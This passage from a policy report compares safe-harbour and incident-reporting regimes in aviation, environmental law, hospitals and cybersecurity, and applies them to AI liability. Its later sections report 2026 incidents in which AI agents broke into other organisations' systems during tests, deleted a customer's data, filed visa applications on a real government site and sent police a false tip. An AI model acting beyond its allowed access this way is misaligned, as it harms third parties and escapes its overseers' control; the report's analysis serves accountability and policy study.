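The European Union applies the same principle to ordinary safety reports. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires pilots, mechanics, controllers and others to report listed types of event within 72 hours. Under the regulation, the sole objective of this reporting is to prevent accidents and incidents, "not to attribute blame or liability". Employers may not penalise staff for what they report, and governments may not bring proceedings over inadvertent violations that they know about only from a report. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law still applies.

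National authorities enter the reports in a shared European database within 30 days of receiving them, according to *What is the reporting flow implied by the Regulation?*, guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA). Aviation regulators across the EU can read them there. Europe both requires reports and protects the people who make them, while NASA's system relies on protection alone.

### What airlines owe passengers

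None of this excuses an airline from paying for injuries. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, which governs most international flights, an airline is strictly liable up to a limit if an accident on board, or during boarding or exit, kills or physically injures a passenger. Since December 2024, the limit has been 151,880 special drawing rights, a unit based on several currencies, or roughly $200,000. Above the limit, the airline must pay unless it proves that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely at fault.

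Suppose turbulence injures a passenger, who loses the equivalent of $500,000. The airline owes the first $200,000 regardless of fault. For the remaining $300,000, the airline bears the burden of proof. It can reduce its payment if the passenger's own negligence contributed to the injury. The Convention rules out punitive damages but preserves the airline's right to recover from others, such as the aircraft's manufacturer. It also requires countries to make their airlines carry adequate insurance.

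These rules give an airline less reason to hide its mistakes. It owes the first $200,000 whether or not it admits one. Above that amount, the airline needs records that show it was careful, though records that show the opposite will hurt it. Its right of recourse gives it a reason to investigate parts and software made by others. Domestic flights often follow different rules. In the United States, domestic passengers generally have to prove negligence.

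Aviation can combine firm liability with protected reports partly because the two mostly apply to different events. NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* points out that the vast majority of incidents create no liability. The pilot who descended to 9,000 feet injured nobody, so confidentiality deprives no victim of evidence. If the pilot had hit another aircraft, NASA would have forwarded the report with the pilot's name, and the wreckage would have made the tracing probability close to one.

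This separation would be harder to achieve for an AI system that wrongly rejects job applicants, because the error is itself the harm.

### How much difference does protection make?

Danish air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports a year before a 2001 law protected them from punishment, and more than 900 in the first year under the new system. The danger had not risen 60-fold, so nearly all the increase must have come from a greater willingness to report. But the law also made reporting compulsory, so the figures do not show how much protection alone would have increased reporting.

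The effect on accidents is much harder to measure. The MIT researcher Arnold Barnett and a colleague estimate that a passenger's risk of dying fell worldwide from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Over the same decades, airlines got more reliable engines, realistic flight simulators and equipment that warns pilots of mountains and other aircraft. NASA says that its reports helped start the development of collision-avoidance equipment, so reporting and technology are not separate causes.

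Comparing airlines that have protected reporting programmes with those that don't would not show whether the programmes improve safety, because an airline that cares more about safety is more likely to start one. NASA calls the number of accidents its reporting system has prevented "unknowable".

As with medical devices and cars, the number of reports is a poor measure of danger. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) runs a shared programme for smaller operators. Monthly reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June (ACSF, *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review*, 2025). The foundation suggested that winter weather and holiday traffic had raised the January figure and that safety had improved, but acknowledged that people might have been reporting less. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026) concluded that its data could show where risks were concentrated but not how much they had changed.

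The people who file reports are not typical of everyone in aviation. Pilots filed 66% of the reports NASA received in April 2026, and mechanics filed 3%. Pilots have more to gain from the immunity because they have licences to protect and controllers can often see their errors on a screen, whereas a mechanic's mistake may stay hidden inside an engine for months. NASA's public database is an even narrower selection, because it includes only the reports NASA's analysts choose. Flight Safety Foundation quotes a programme official who said flat funding kept the programme from selecting more.

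### What pilots could not report about the 737 MAX

Despite these systems, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which Boeing made more powerful during development and which could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided what training airline pilots needed. A jury acquitted one of the two of fraud in 2022. The pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS, so airline crews could not have warned anyone about it before it failed.

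The first public failure repeated the pattern of 1974. On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air plane in Indonesia. The crew saved the aircraft by switching off the motor that moved part of the tail, but their log entry did not mention this step or the continuous stall warning. The next day, the same aircraft crashed with a different crew, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators later listed the incomplete log entry among the factors that contributed to the crash.

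Information then spread quickly. Within ten days, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the fault, and Indonesia published a preliminary report in November. American pilots complained to NASA that their manuals were inadequate. In December, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the software wasn't fixed, but it still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a fix. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. The FAA had enough warning before this crash but had not acted on it strongly enough.

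In 2017, Boeing's engineers discovered that an alert meant to tell pilots when two sensors disagreed did not work on most 737 MAX aircraft. The company also kept this from the FAA and the airlines until after the first crash. Protecting pilots who report problems does not change a manufacturer's decision to keep quiet about a fault.

The FAA's disclosure programme could have spared Boeing civil penalties for violations it reported and corrected, but not the commercial cost of being open about MCAS. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training for the 737 MAX, so it had a strong reason to play down anything new about the plane.

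The lawsuits brought families compensation but revealed only part of what had happened. In 2021, Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash, and the families' lawyers agreed not to seek punitive damages. Trials could then focus on how much each family should receive, with much less need to examine what Boeing's managers had known. The first verdict came in November 2025, when a jury awarded one family $28 million.

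Congress had already responded in 2020 by requiring manufacturers themselves to tell the FAA about safety-critical features of a new design, including systems that can move the flight controls without the pilot's direct input. Congress also barred the FAA from publishing some of the information submitted under the same law, and in 2024 it extended that protection to material from companies' safety management systems.

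## Safe harbours for companies

Most of aviation's protections cover individual employees. A company that reports its own failure may face a fine, prosecution and lawsuits from victims, and a safe harbour against one of these can leave it exposed to the other two.

### What lawmakers have to decide

Lawmakers designing a safe harbour must decide whether it covers only the developer of an AI system or also the deployer, and whether it blocks fines, prosecution or claims for damages. They must also decide what a company has to do to qualify. It might have to report a fault, like an agent deleting customers' files, repair the fault, or have followed a safety standard all along. Lawmakers also set conditions, such as a deadline, and decide how a company loses the protection, for example by lying in its report.

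Four American schemes, two of them run by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the federal health department and two by individual states, made these choices differently:

| Scheme | What the company must do | What it gains | What it still faces | How it can lose the protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA audit policy | Find, report and fix its own violation | A lower fine | Private lawsuits, and the part of the fine that recovers its savings | Late report or repair, repeat violation, serious harm |
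| State audit privilege | Audit its own compliance | The audit stays out of court and enforcement | Cases built on other evidence | Typically, failing to correct the violation |
| State audit immunity | Report a violation found in an audit | No penalty | Private lawsuits | Failing to cooperate with the investigation |
| Patient Safety Act | Send its analysis of an error to a patient safety organisation | The analysis stays out of court | Cases built on medical records and other evidence | In some courts, keeping the document to satisfy another law |

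A safe harbour's effect on how careful developers are depends largely on what happens to victims' claims. In this invented example, a precaution costs a developer 1 and cuts the chance of a harm of 100 from 5% to 2%. This reduces the expected harm by 3, which is more than the precaution costs, so taking it is worthwhile for society. The developer is strictly liable and reports every harm, and the example leaves out fines.

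| Safe harbour | Damages the precaution saves the developer | Does the developer take it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Yes |
| Evidence protection, where 80% of victims can prove their case without the report | 2.4 | Yes |
| Evidence protection, where 20% can | 0.6 | No |
| Immunity from damages for reporting | 0 | No |
| Immunity from damages for meeting a standard that requires the precaution | 5 | Yes |
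| Immunity from damages for meeting a standard that omits the precaution | 0 | No |

A waiver that covers only fines leaves the victims' claims in place, so the precaution still saves the developer 3 in damages.

### The environmental audit policy

EPA has offered companies a safe harbour since 1995. Part of an EPA fine recovers the money a company saved by breaking the rules, and the rest, the "gravity" component, punishes the company. EPA waives the whole gravity component if the company found the violation through a systematic audit, reported it within 21 days without prompting, corrected it within 60 days and took steps to prevent a repeat. If the company met the other conditions but found the violation another way, EPA cuts the gravity component by 75%. EPA also generally doesn't recommend prosecution.

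EPA's Audit Policy is still in use. Its latest text dates from 2000, and EPA updated its guidance in 2021, according to JD Supra's *How EPA's Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses*. In its 2025 financial year, EPA (2026) received 538 disclosures or audit agreements with new owners, covering violations at 957 facilities. These totals do not show how serious the violations were.

*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared 137 cases that companies had disclosed under the policy, containing about 3,400 violations, with more than 18,000 cases from EPA's ordinary enforcement between 1994 and 1999.

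| | Audit policy | Ordinary enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Share of violations that concerned reporting or record-keeping | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Average fine per violation, before any reduction for disclosure | $5,674 | $17,800 in EPA's own proceedings, $527,236 in court |

The telephone company GTE, for example, disclosed 511 failures to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. Few companies reported actual pollution.

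One explanation is the structure of the fine. Let *F* be the full fine, *g* the share of it that EPA waives if the company reports, and *q* the chance that EPA finds the violation on its own. A company that reports pays (1 − *g*)*F*, and one that stays silent expects to pay *qF*, so reporting is cheaper if *q* is greater than 1 − *g*. GTE had saved only $52,264 by not filing its notices, while the gravity component, which EPA waives, was $2.38 million, or 98% of the total. Reporting was therefore cheaper if the chance of discovery was above about 2%. If a factory had saved a lot of money by not treating its waste, and the gravity component was only 40% of its fine, reporting would be cheaper only if the chance of discovery was above 60%. Increasing both parts of the fine in proportion would not change the factory's decision, because *F* appears on both sides of the comparison.

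Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest other explanations that their data cannot separate. Paperwork errors may be cheaper to find than leaks. A company might disclose minor violations to win EPA's goodwill or distract it from worse ones. Companies may also fear private lawsuits, because citizens can sue over some pollution but generally not over a report that was filed late. The policy also excludes violations that cause serious harm, which further skews disclosures toward minor ones. A regulator that copied this design for AI could receive hundreds of reports about missing documentation and very few about agents that had hurt someone.

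The disclosures may still be evidence about the companies that make them. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) found that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution, and that regulators inspected them less. But the evidence for both effects was strong only among facilities that already had clean records. A regulator could therefore reserve lighter inspections for companies with good records, although a new AI company has no record to check.

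Companies appear to disclose violations partly because they expect to be caught. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007) describes earlier work in which facilities were more likely to report themselves after an inspection or a prosecution, though the evidence is mixed. EPA's campaigns are consistent with this. In 1996 it wrote to 22 steel mills in the Midwest, offering reduced penalties to those that audited themselves and announcing inspections for the following year. Twelve of the companies disclosed violations, but there was no comparison group, so it is unclear how many would have done so anyway.

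### Privilege and immunity in the states

Many companies thought EPA's policy was too weak, because it was only a guideline and did nothing to keep audit documents out of court. More than 20 states passed stronger laws in the 1990s. Some created an audit privilege, which limited the use of audit documents as evidence. Some gave companies immunity from penalties, and most of those states also created the privilege.

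The first large survey found no effect. The National Conference of State Legislatures asked environmental managers at 988 factories about their audits, and Stoner and Miller (1999), in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*, report the answers:

| | States with an audit law | States with only an audit policy | States with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
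| Factories that audit themselves | 78% | 82% | 80% |
| Auditing factories that had ever disclosed a violation | 28% | 29% | 29% |

About 90% of the factories that audited said a very important reason was to find and correct violations before an inspector did. Stoner and Miller conclude that inspections, not audit laws, motivate audits. They worked for EPA, which had long opposed these laws. EPA paid for the survey but did not write the questions. Only 41% of the factories approached took part. The disclosure question covered all past disclosures, including any from before the laws passed, so it could easily miss a recent change.

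*Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) compared changes in toxic emissions from 93 industries across the 50 states from 1989 to 2003, as states adopted different laws on self-auditing. It allowed for fixed differences between industries and states and for national trends. In the main estimate, which covered three policies, audit privilege reduced emissions by about 15.7% of the average level, and complete immunity increased them by about 11.7%. The effects were smaller, at −8.1% and +4.5%, in a version that allowed for the previous year's emissions. Laws that copied EPA's partial reduction in fines also seemed to lower emissions, but less reliably.

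Their explanation is that both protections encourage companies to audit themselves and so catch problems early, but also give them less reason to prevent violations, because a company that reports itself pays less. The gain from auditing outweighed the loss of deterrence under privilege but not under complete immunity. Twenty states combined the two protections, and adding the main estimates together implies that emissions there fell by only about 4%. The published version, *Self-Policing Statutes* (Guerrero and Innes, 2013), reaches the same conclusion about privilege and immunity.

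The survey and the pollution study are hard to reconcile. Guerrero and Innes credit privilege with encouraging audits, but they did not measure auditing. The survey measured it and found no more audits in states with audit laws. Privilege might have made audits franker without making them more common. The pollution study also relies on emissions data that factories reported themselves, and states did not adopt these laws at random. Still, it is the best available comparison of privilege with immunity, and it found that the two had opposite effects on harm.

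### Protected reports about patients

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals voluntarily send reports and analyses of errors to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that studies them and suggests improvements. Lawyers generally cannot obtain this material in a lawsuit. They can still obtain the patient's medical record and other original documents, because the Act is meant to protect the hospital's analysis of an error without hiding what happened to the patient.

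Congress hoped that these organisations would pool their reports nationally, as NASA does for pilots, but most haven't. *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (HHS OIG, 2025), a review by the health department's inspector general, found that between 3 and 13 of them sent data to the national database each year from 2010 to 2022. There were 108 such organisations in 2023. The inspector general concludes that the programme "has fallen short" nationally, although an earlier review found that more than half of acute care hospitals worked with one of the organisations and nearly all of those hospitals valued it.

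Fear of lawsuits was one of several obstacles to sharing data. Hospitals told HHS OIG that they were unsure how far the legal protection reached, and some hesitated to share data for that reason. The national database also accepts only one standard format, and in 2019 HHS OIG reported that 31 of 74 organisations could not contribute because they did not use it. In addition, hospitals must often describe the same event differently to several agencies. By March 2026, the department had clarified the limits on the use of the national database's material, but HHS OIG still listed its recommendations on new technology and on coordination with other safety programmes as unfinished.

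A privilege also protects only the reports that people write, and hospitals' own monitoring missed 49% of the events that harmed Medicare patients in 2018. A quarter of Medicare patients in hospital suffered some harm that year, compared with 27% in 2008, before the programme had got going. These figures give no sign of a large improvement, but they don't show that the Act failed, because nobody knows what would have happened without it.

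### Where courts narrowed the protection

The hospitals' uncertainty has a basis in case law. Many states require hospitals to record serious incidents, and a hospital may keep the same document in its protected system. A patient's estate sought an event report that a Kentucky hospital had created after her death. An appeals court shielded the report, but the state's supreme court reversed that decision in *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (Scott, 2014).

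Florida's courts ruled similarly. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida (2017) asked the US Supreme Court to stop them from treating records inside its protected system as though it had kept them separately, but the Court declined to hear the case. MedCity News describes a later Pennsylvania ruling, *Ungurian v. Beyzman*, as continuing to erode the privilege. A federal appeals court has since ruled the other way. In *In re Baycare Medical Group Inc*, Judge Brasher held that a document can qualify for the privilege even if reporting to a patient safety organisation was not its "sole purpose".

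In December 2025, Kentucky's supreme court distinguished more clearly between privileged and unprivileged records, in a case about a patient who fell in hospital. Jackson Kelly's *Kentucky Supreme Court Peer Review Privilege Decision re Hospital Root Cause Analysis* (2026) explains that the court protected the hospital's root cause analysis, its study of why the fall had happened. But the court did not protect incident reports that the hospital had to make anyway, according to Casemine's *Baptist Healthcare System, Inc. d/b/a Baptist Health Paducah v. Kitchen & Jones*.

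Schwarcz and colleagues propose a similar division for cyberattacks, in which facts must be disclosed but analysis stays confidential. If PocketOS had sued Railway under such a rule, it could have obtained the record of the deletion command but not the engineers' discussion of why the interface had allowed it. A hospital or hosting company that cannot predict whether a document will be protected has to assume that a court may release it, so 20 years of conflicting rulings have probably greatly weakened the Act's effect on candour.

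### Hospitals that admit errors and offer to pay

Some hospitals encourage openness without legal immunity. Under a disclosure-and-offer programme, the hospital investigates an injury, tells the patient what it found and offers compensation if its care was at fault. The patient can refuse the offer and sue.

The University of Michigan Health System adopted this approach in the early 2000s. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The time to resolve a typical claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95. These figures compare one system before and after the change, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan during part of the period.

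Later evidence from Massachusetts is more modest. Four hospitals ran such a programme between 2013 and 2015, and 5% of the events they handled led to claims or lawsuits. The median payment was $75,000. Some of the four had better trends in new claims or legal costs than similar hospitals, and none had worse.

Admitting fault therefore does not have to cause a surge in lawsuits, at least when the hospital also offers to pay. In the earlier reporting condition, the programme lowers *R*, the legal and reputational cost of exposure, while leaving damages in place. But it works best when the company knows whom it has harmed. A hospital can visit the injured patient, whereas a developer whose model has wrongly rejected job applicants may have to search a deployer's records to find them. The hospital gives its explanation to the patient, so other hospitals learn from it only if someone passes it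 on.

### Sharing cyber threats

Congress gave companies a narrower protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act protected them from lawsuits over sharing technical warning signs of a hacking attack, such as a malicious web address. Companies had to remove personal information unrelated to the threat, and regulators generally could not use the shared information to punish them. Customers could still sue a company over weak security that had let a hacker in.

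Legal protection did not guarantee much sharing. Between 2020 and 2022, the number of warning signs passing through the government's automated service fell by 93%. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general traced most of the fall to one federal agency that had stopped contributing, so the earlier totals were a poor measure of companies' willingness to share. The law then lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress temporarily revived it.

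Companies can share a malicious web address so that others can block it, without revealing what the victim did wrong. In reports of AI failures, the useful information is harder to separate from the mistakes of those involved. An account of the PocketOS deletion that left out the over-powerful token and the missing delay would have protected everyone's reputation, but other hosts would have learned almost nothing from it.

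### Protecting outside researchers

People outside AI companies also find faults, and they take legal risks when they do. A researcher who tests whether an agent will leak private data may break the developer's terms of use and could lose their account or face a claim under computer-access law. A safe harbour for researchers would stop the developer, and perhaps prosecutors, from punishing good-faith testing.

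*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends such protection for both research and auditing, provided auditors follow established best practices. It also recommends that the protection avoid a "liability gap". If a careless tester exposed customers' medical records, for example, those customers should still have someone to sue.

This protection does not change the developer's own liability, and it may increase the tracing probability. In the earlier example, raising that probability from 30% to 50% cut the penalty needed to make a company report from 28 to 12. A researcher's report also puts the developer on notice, which could help a later victim prove that the developer knew about the fault.

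Researchers also need somewhere to send their reports. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 channels for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and eight shared reports or coordinated with other organisations. Only one gave guidance on child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal for a researcher to keep even as evidence. Many researchers did not know that the developers' channels existed. Longpre and colleagues built a single form that can send the same report to several developers and databases. This would help when one flaw affects many models, but it does not prevent a developer from suing the researcher.

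### Lower penalties for companies that find their own violations

Texas has applied the idea behind audit immunity to AI. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on January 1, 2026, and bans a short list of practices, such as developing AI to encourage self-harm. Only the state attorney general can enforce the Act, and must first give the company 60 days to correct the violation. A company also has a defence if it discovered the violation through adversarial testing, through feedback from others, or through an internal review while substantially following a recognised framework for managing AI risk.

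The defence rewards a company for looking for faults, which Polinsky and Shavell's model suggests is worth encouraging. Unlike EPA's policy, it does not require the company to report what it finds. Pfaff and Sanchirico argue that a rule of this kind can work, because a company that finds and fixes a violation without reporting it has still served the law's purpose. The fix protects the company's own customers, but if its agent had misread a common type of web page, other developers would have to discover the same fault themselves.

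A safe harbour aimed at learning would keep the reward for testing but add a deadline for telling the regulator, as EPA does. It would also have to avoid attracting the many trivial reports that EPA receives. Since companies withhold violations that saved them a lot of money, one option is to waive more of the fine for reports of actual harm than for reports of missing paperwork. This would weaken deterrence of harmful violations, where it matters most, unless victims could still claim damages.

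### Shields for following a standard

The most ambitious proposals would limit AI developers' liability to people harmed by their systems. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball suggested that companies or a standards body could set best practices for managing risk, and companies that met them would have an effective safe harbour from liability. This would turn strict liability into something close to negligence, except that whoever writes the standard would decide what counts as reasonable care.

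One reader objected to treating compliance as a conclusive shield. Negligence law already lets a company present its compliance as evidence of care, but leaves the jury free to disagree. A conclusive shield would take that judgment from the jury and give it to an industry with money at stake. The reader expected standards written under market pressure to gradually become a formality, and thought a body with public oversight would be much better. The people most affected would be bystanders, who never signed a contract with the developer and could not have prevented the harm.

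Ball replied that judges and juries are poorly placed to decide highly technical questions and that the evidence that lawsuits make companies safer is weak. Another reader said that American carmakers meet demanding international software standards and still get sued at home. If complying with a good standard gives companies no protection, they have less reason to comply. Likewise, in the fifth row of the earlier table, the shield gave the developer an even stronger reason to take the precaution than liability alone did.

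The RISE Act, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in Congress in June 2025, would cover AI that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use to serve clients. A developer would be immune from claims over the system's errors if it published a description of the model and its instructions and documented its known failures. It would have to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering an important new failure. A developer that acted recklessly or fraudulently would lose this protection. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

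The duty to update could spread useful lessons, because other developers could read about each new failure within a month. But it applies only to failures the developer has discovered, so a developer that never looked for failures would keep its immunity and have nothing to publish. An injured client could still sue the doctor or lawyer, who may know little about why the system failed and could no longer bring the developer into the case.

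In *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the US Senate, Arnold (2023) suggested a more limited exchange, in which developers might be strictly liable when criminals misuse stolen or openly released models but could apply for a safe harbour. Arnold also wanted separate duties to monitor systems after release and to report and respond to harms, so a company would have to report failures whether or not it qualified for the safe harbour.

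Guerrero and Innes found that pollution rose under complete immunity, which is the best evidence that shields make companies less careful. Defenders can answer that the same study found no such rise under partial relief with strict conditions, and that makers of medical devices got immunity from many design claims only after a demanding review. Lawmakers could copy those conditions by excluding reckless conduct and repeated failures, ending the protection when a system changes, and letting victims rebut the presumption that the company took care.

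Excluding serious harm limits learning more, because those incidents are often the most informative. EPA's exclusion keeps companies liable for their worst violations but gives them no reason to report those violations. For AI, a law could require companies to report serious harm, leave victims' claims intact and protect only the company's analysis of the cause.

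## AI agents: incidents, reporting duties and liability in 2026

In 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. No reporting law clearly covered these intrusions, so the companies largely decided what to disclose and when. The models were working for their developers rather than customers, but they acted on real systems. Their failures raised the same problems of detection, records and blame as the PocketOS deletion.

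### Why an agent's failure is hard to learn from

In the PocketOS incident, four companies each held part of the explanation, mostly in private logs. An agent also combines tools, data and helper agents while it works. *Beyond Predictable Paths* points out that the conditions behind a failure may therefore never have existed during testing, and that the combination can fail even when every component works as intended.

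Repeating a task may not reproduce an agent's failure, because the agent can act differently each time. If a fault appears in one run out of 1,000, an investigator who repeats the task 1,000 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing it, and needs about 3,000 runs to cut that chance to 5%. A developer can do that many runs, but an outsider usually lacks the same model version, instructions and tools, and so cannot repeat even one run faithfully.

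An agent with internet access can also harm an organisation that has never dealt with the agent's developer, has no logs of what it did and does not know that an AI was involved. PocketOS, by contrast, had chosen to use Cursor and knew at once what had gone wrong.

Finally, nobody has agreed on a unit of exposure for agents. In this invented example, Agent A answers billing questions and Agent B writes software for hours at a time:

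| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Actions per task | 10 | 1,000 |
| Incidents | 20 | 10 |
| Incidents per 1,000 tasks | 2 | 10 |
| Incidents per 1,000 actions | 0.2 | 0.01 |

Agent B looks five times as dangerous as Agent A per task, but Agent A looks 20 times as dangerous per action. The rate per task suits a customer deciding whether to hand over a job, while the rate per action is a better measure of how often the agent makes a bad decision.

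Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is one of the few public accounts that gives both the number of intrusions and the number of runs reviewed, so a rate can be calculated. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet and found six that led to intrusions, or about one in 23,500. Short and long runs count equally in this rate. The runs were also hacking exercises, which are a poor guide to how often an agent would break into a system during an ordinary task such as booking a flight.

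### What a report should contain

*Beyond Predictable Paths* sets out what investigators need to know about an agent. The paper is mainly about attacks on agents, but it notes that the same description could serve when the agent itself caused the incident. Applied to the PocketOS deletion, its main items would answer these questions:

| What to record | What it would help explain at PocketOS |
|---|---|
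| Messages between user and agent, and the agent's written reasoning | Why the agent decided to delete the volume |
| Data and memory that the agent read or changed, with versions | How it came across the access token |
| Tools it could use, and tools it did use | Whether anyone had meant it to reach Railway's interface |
| Intended and actual autonomy | Whether a person was supposed to approve deletions |
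| Identity and permissions behind each action | Whose token it used, and what the token allowed |
| Other agents and components, and the messages between them | Whether another program had passed or checked the command |

The remedy depends on whether the problem was what the agent could do or what it did. If the agent used a tool that nobody meant it to have, the deployer should remove the tool. If it misused a tool that it needed, the developer may have to change the model.

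These records also need to be stored where the agent cannot edit them, in case it is compromised. The EU's AI Act requires the logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but it does not specify which tool calls or memory changes they must include. Six months may also be too short if an attacker plants false information in an agent's memory gradually.

A company can keep detailed logs without publishing them all. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests protecting privacy by avoiding narrative in standard reports and using categories broad enough to contain several incidents each. It also suggests different levels of detail for the public, for engineers trying to reproduce the failure and for courts. Public reports that list only categories, such as "excessive permissions", would be much less useful to other companies.

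### Four companies, four disclosures

The table shows how the intrusions became known. Irregular is a security firm that tests AI models for their developers.

| Developer | Systems entered | How the developer found out | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | Its own security alert on July 19, after Hugging Face had announced a breach | July 21 |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | Its own review on July 23 and 24 | July 30 |
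| Meta | One company | Irregular told it in late July | August |
| Google | Three companies | Irregular told it in late July | September 18 |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the OpenAI intrusion first. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, said an autonomous agent had entered its systems and that the company did not know which model was behind it. The company had already gone to the police. It tried to use leading commercial models to analyse its log of more than 17,000 events, but their safeguards blocked the work because the log contained real attack commands, so it used a model on its own computers instead.

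Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the breach on July 16 without realising that its own models were responsible. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials it had found in a separate investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI then linked its models to the breach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI's announcement came five days after Hugging Face's.

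The first accounts were incomplete. OpenAI (2026) published a preliminary notice and added a week later that its models had also used other people's accounts on four other services. Hugging Face also updated its account, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, with a detailed timeline on July 27 and a correction about third parties on July 30. On August 26, OpenAI published a full technical report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent report on the models' behaviour.

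The fuller account also changed the answer to when OpenAI knew. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that in late May an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant this was. A deadline that runs from the day a company "knew" could therefore have started in May, on July 5, on July 19 or on July 20, depending on whose knowledge counts and what they had to understand.

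OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to begin its own review two days later. Anthropic found the intrusions within a day, told Irregular and the victims on July 27, and went public three days later. The two victims it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions, the earliest of which dated from April. One company's disclosure thus led another to find failures that might otherwise have stayed hidden. In its report, Anthropic also urged other developers to review their own tests, and it later disclosed a fourth intrusion.

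*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular attributes breaches at all four developers to a single issue in its tests. The Hugging Face intrusion came out of OpenAI's internal testing and seems to have been separate. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration", according to *Autonomous AI hacks Raise Thorny Questions of Legal Accountability* (Tucker, 2026). Google's intrusions took place in May. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the company did not think it had to disclose them publicly. It disclosed them only when a newspaper asked, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis.

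Fischer and Presta also describe a later OpenAI case, in which an agent breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system. OpenAI waited a month before telling the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

The reporting condition set out earlier explains OpenAI's quick admission to Hugging Face better than it explains Anthropic's disclosure. Hugging Face had called in the police and was studying the attack, so OpenAI had good reason to expect that someone would trace it. Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing, so staying silent seemed to carry little risk. But Irregular would also have known, and after OpenAI's announcement Anthropic could gain a reputation for candour by coming forward. Google heard from Irregular at about the same time and kept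 quiet for seven weeks. US law treated Anthropic and Google alike, so the difference must have come from something else, such as how each judged the effect on its reputation.

### Slow detection

In October, Anthropic disclosed further incidents, which it considered less serious. It found that a model it was testing on a practice copy of a government form had gone to the real State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the company notified the department on October 8, a day before it told the public. Anthropic did not name the agencies involved; some of those affected had asked it not to, according to *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026).

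In July, another model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic discovered this in late September, and the police learned of the incident in early October (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The police complained of a delay of about two months. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a strict deadline for reporting known incidents would have shortened the delay by a week or two at most. Checking test logs every week would have shortened it far more.

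### Reporting duties

Several laws require AI developers to report failures, but each one applies only to certain systems and certain kinds of harm:

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models | 72 hours | Starts at the beginning of 2027 |
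| Illinois's SB 315 | Developers of the most advanced models | 72 hours | Starts at the beginning of 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days, or less for deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure | In force since August 2, 2026, but most rules for high-risk systems start later |

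Apart from the deception cases mentioned earlier, "critical safety incidents" under SB 53 involve death, injury or a catastrophe. California officials said that the Hugging Face intrusion fell below this threshold, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition, so their shorter deadlines would not have made the 2026 intrusions reportable either. Fischer and Presta conclude that no such breakout has clearly met the definition.

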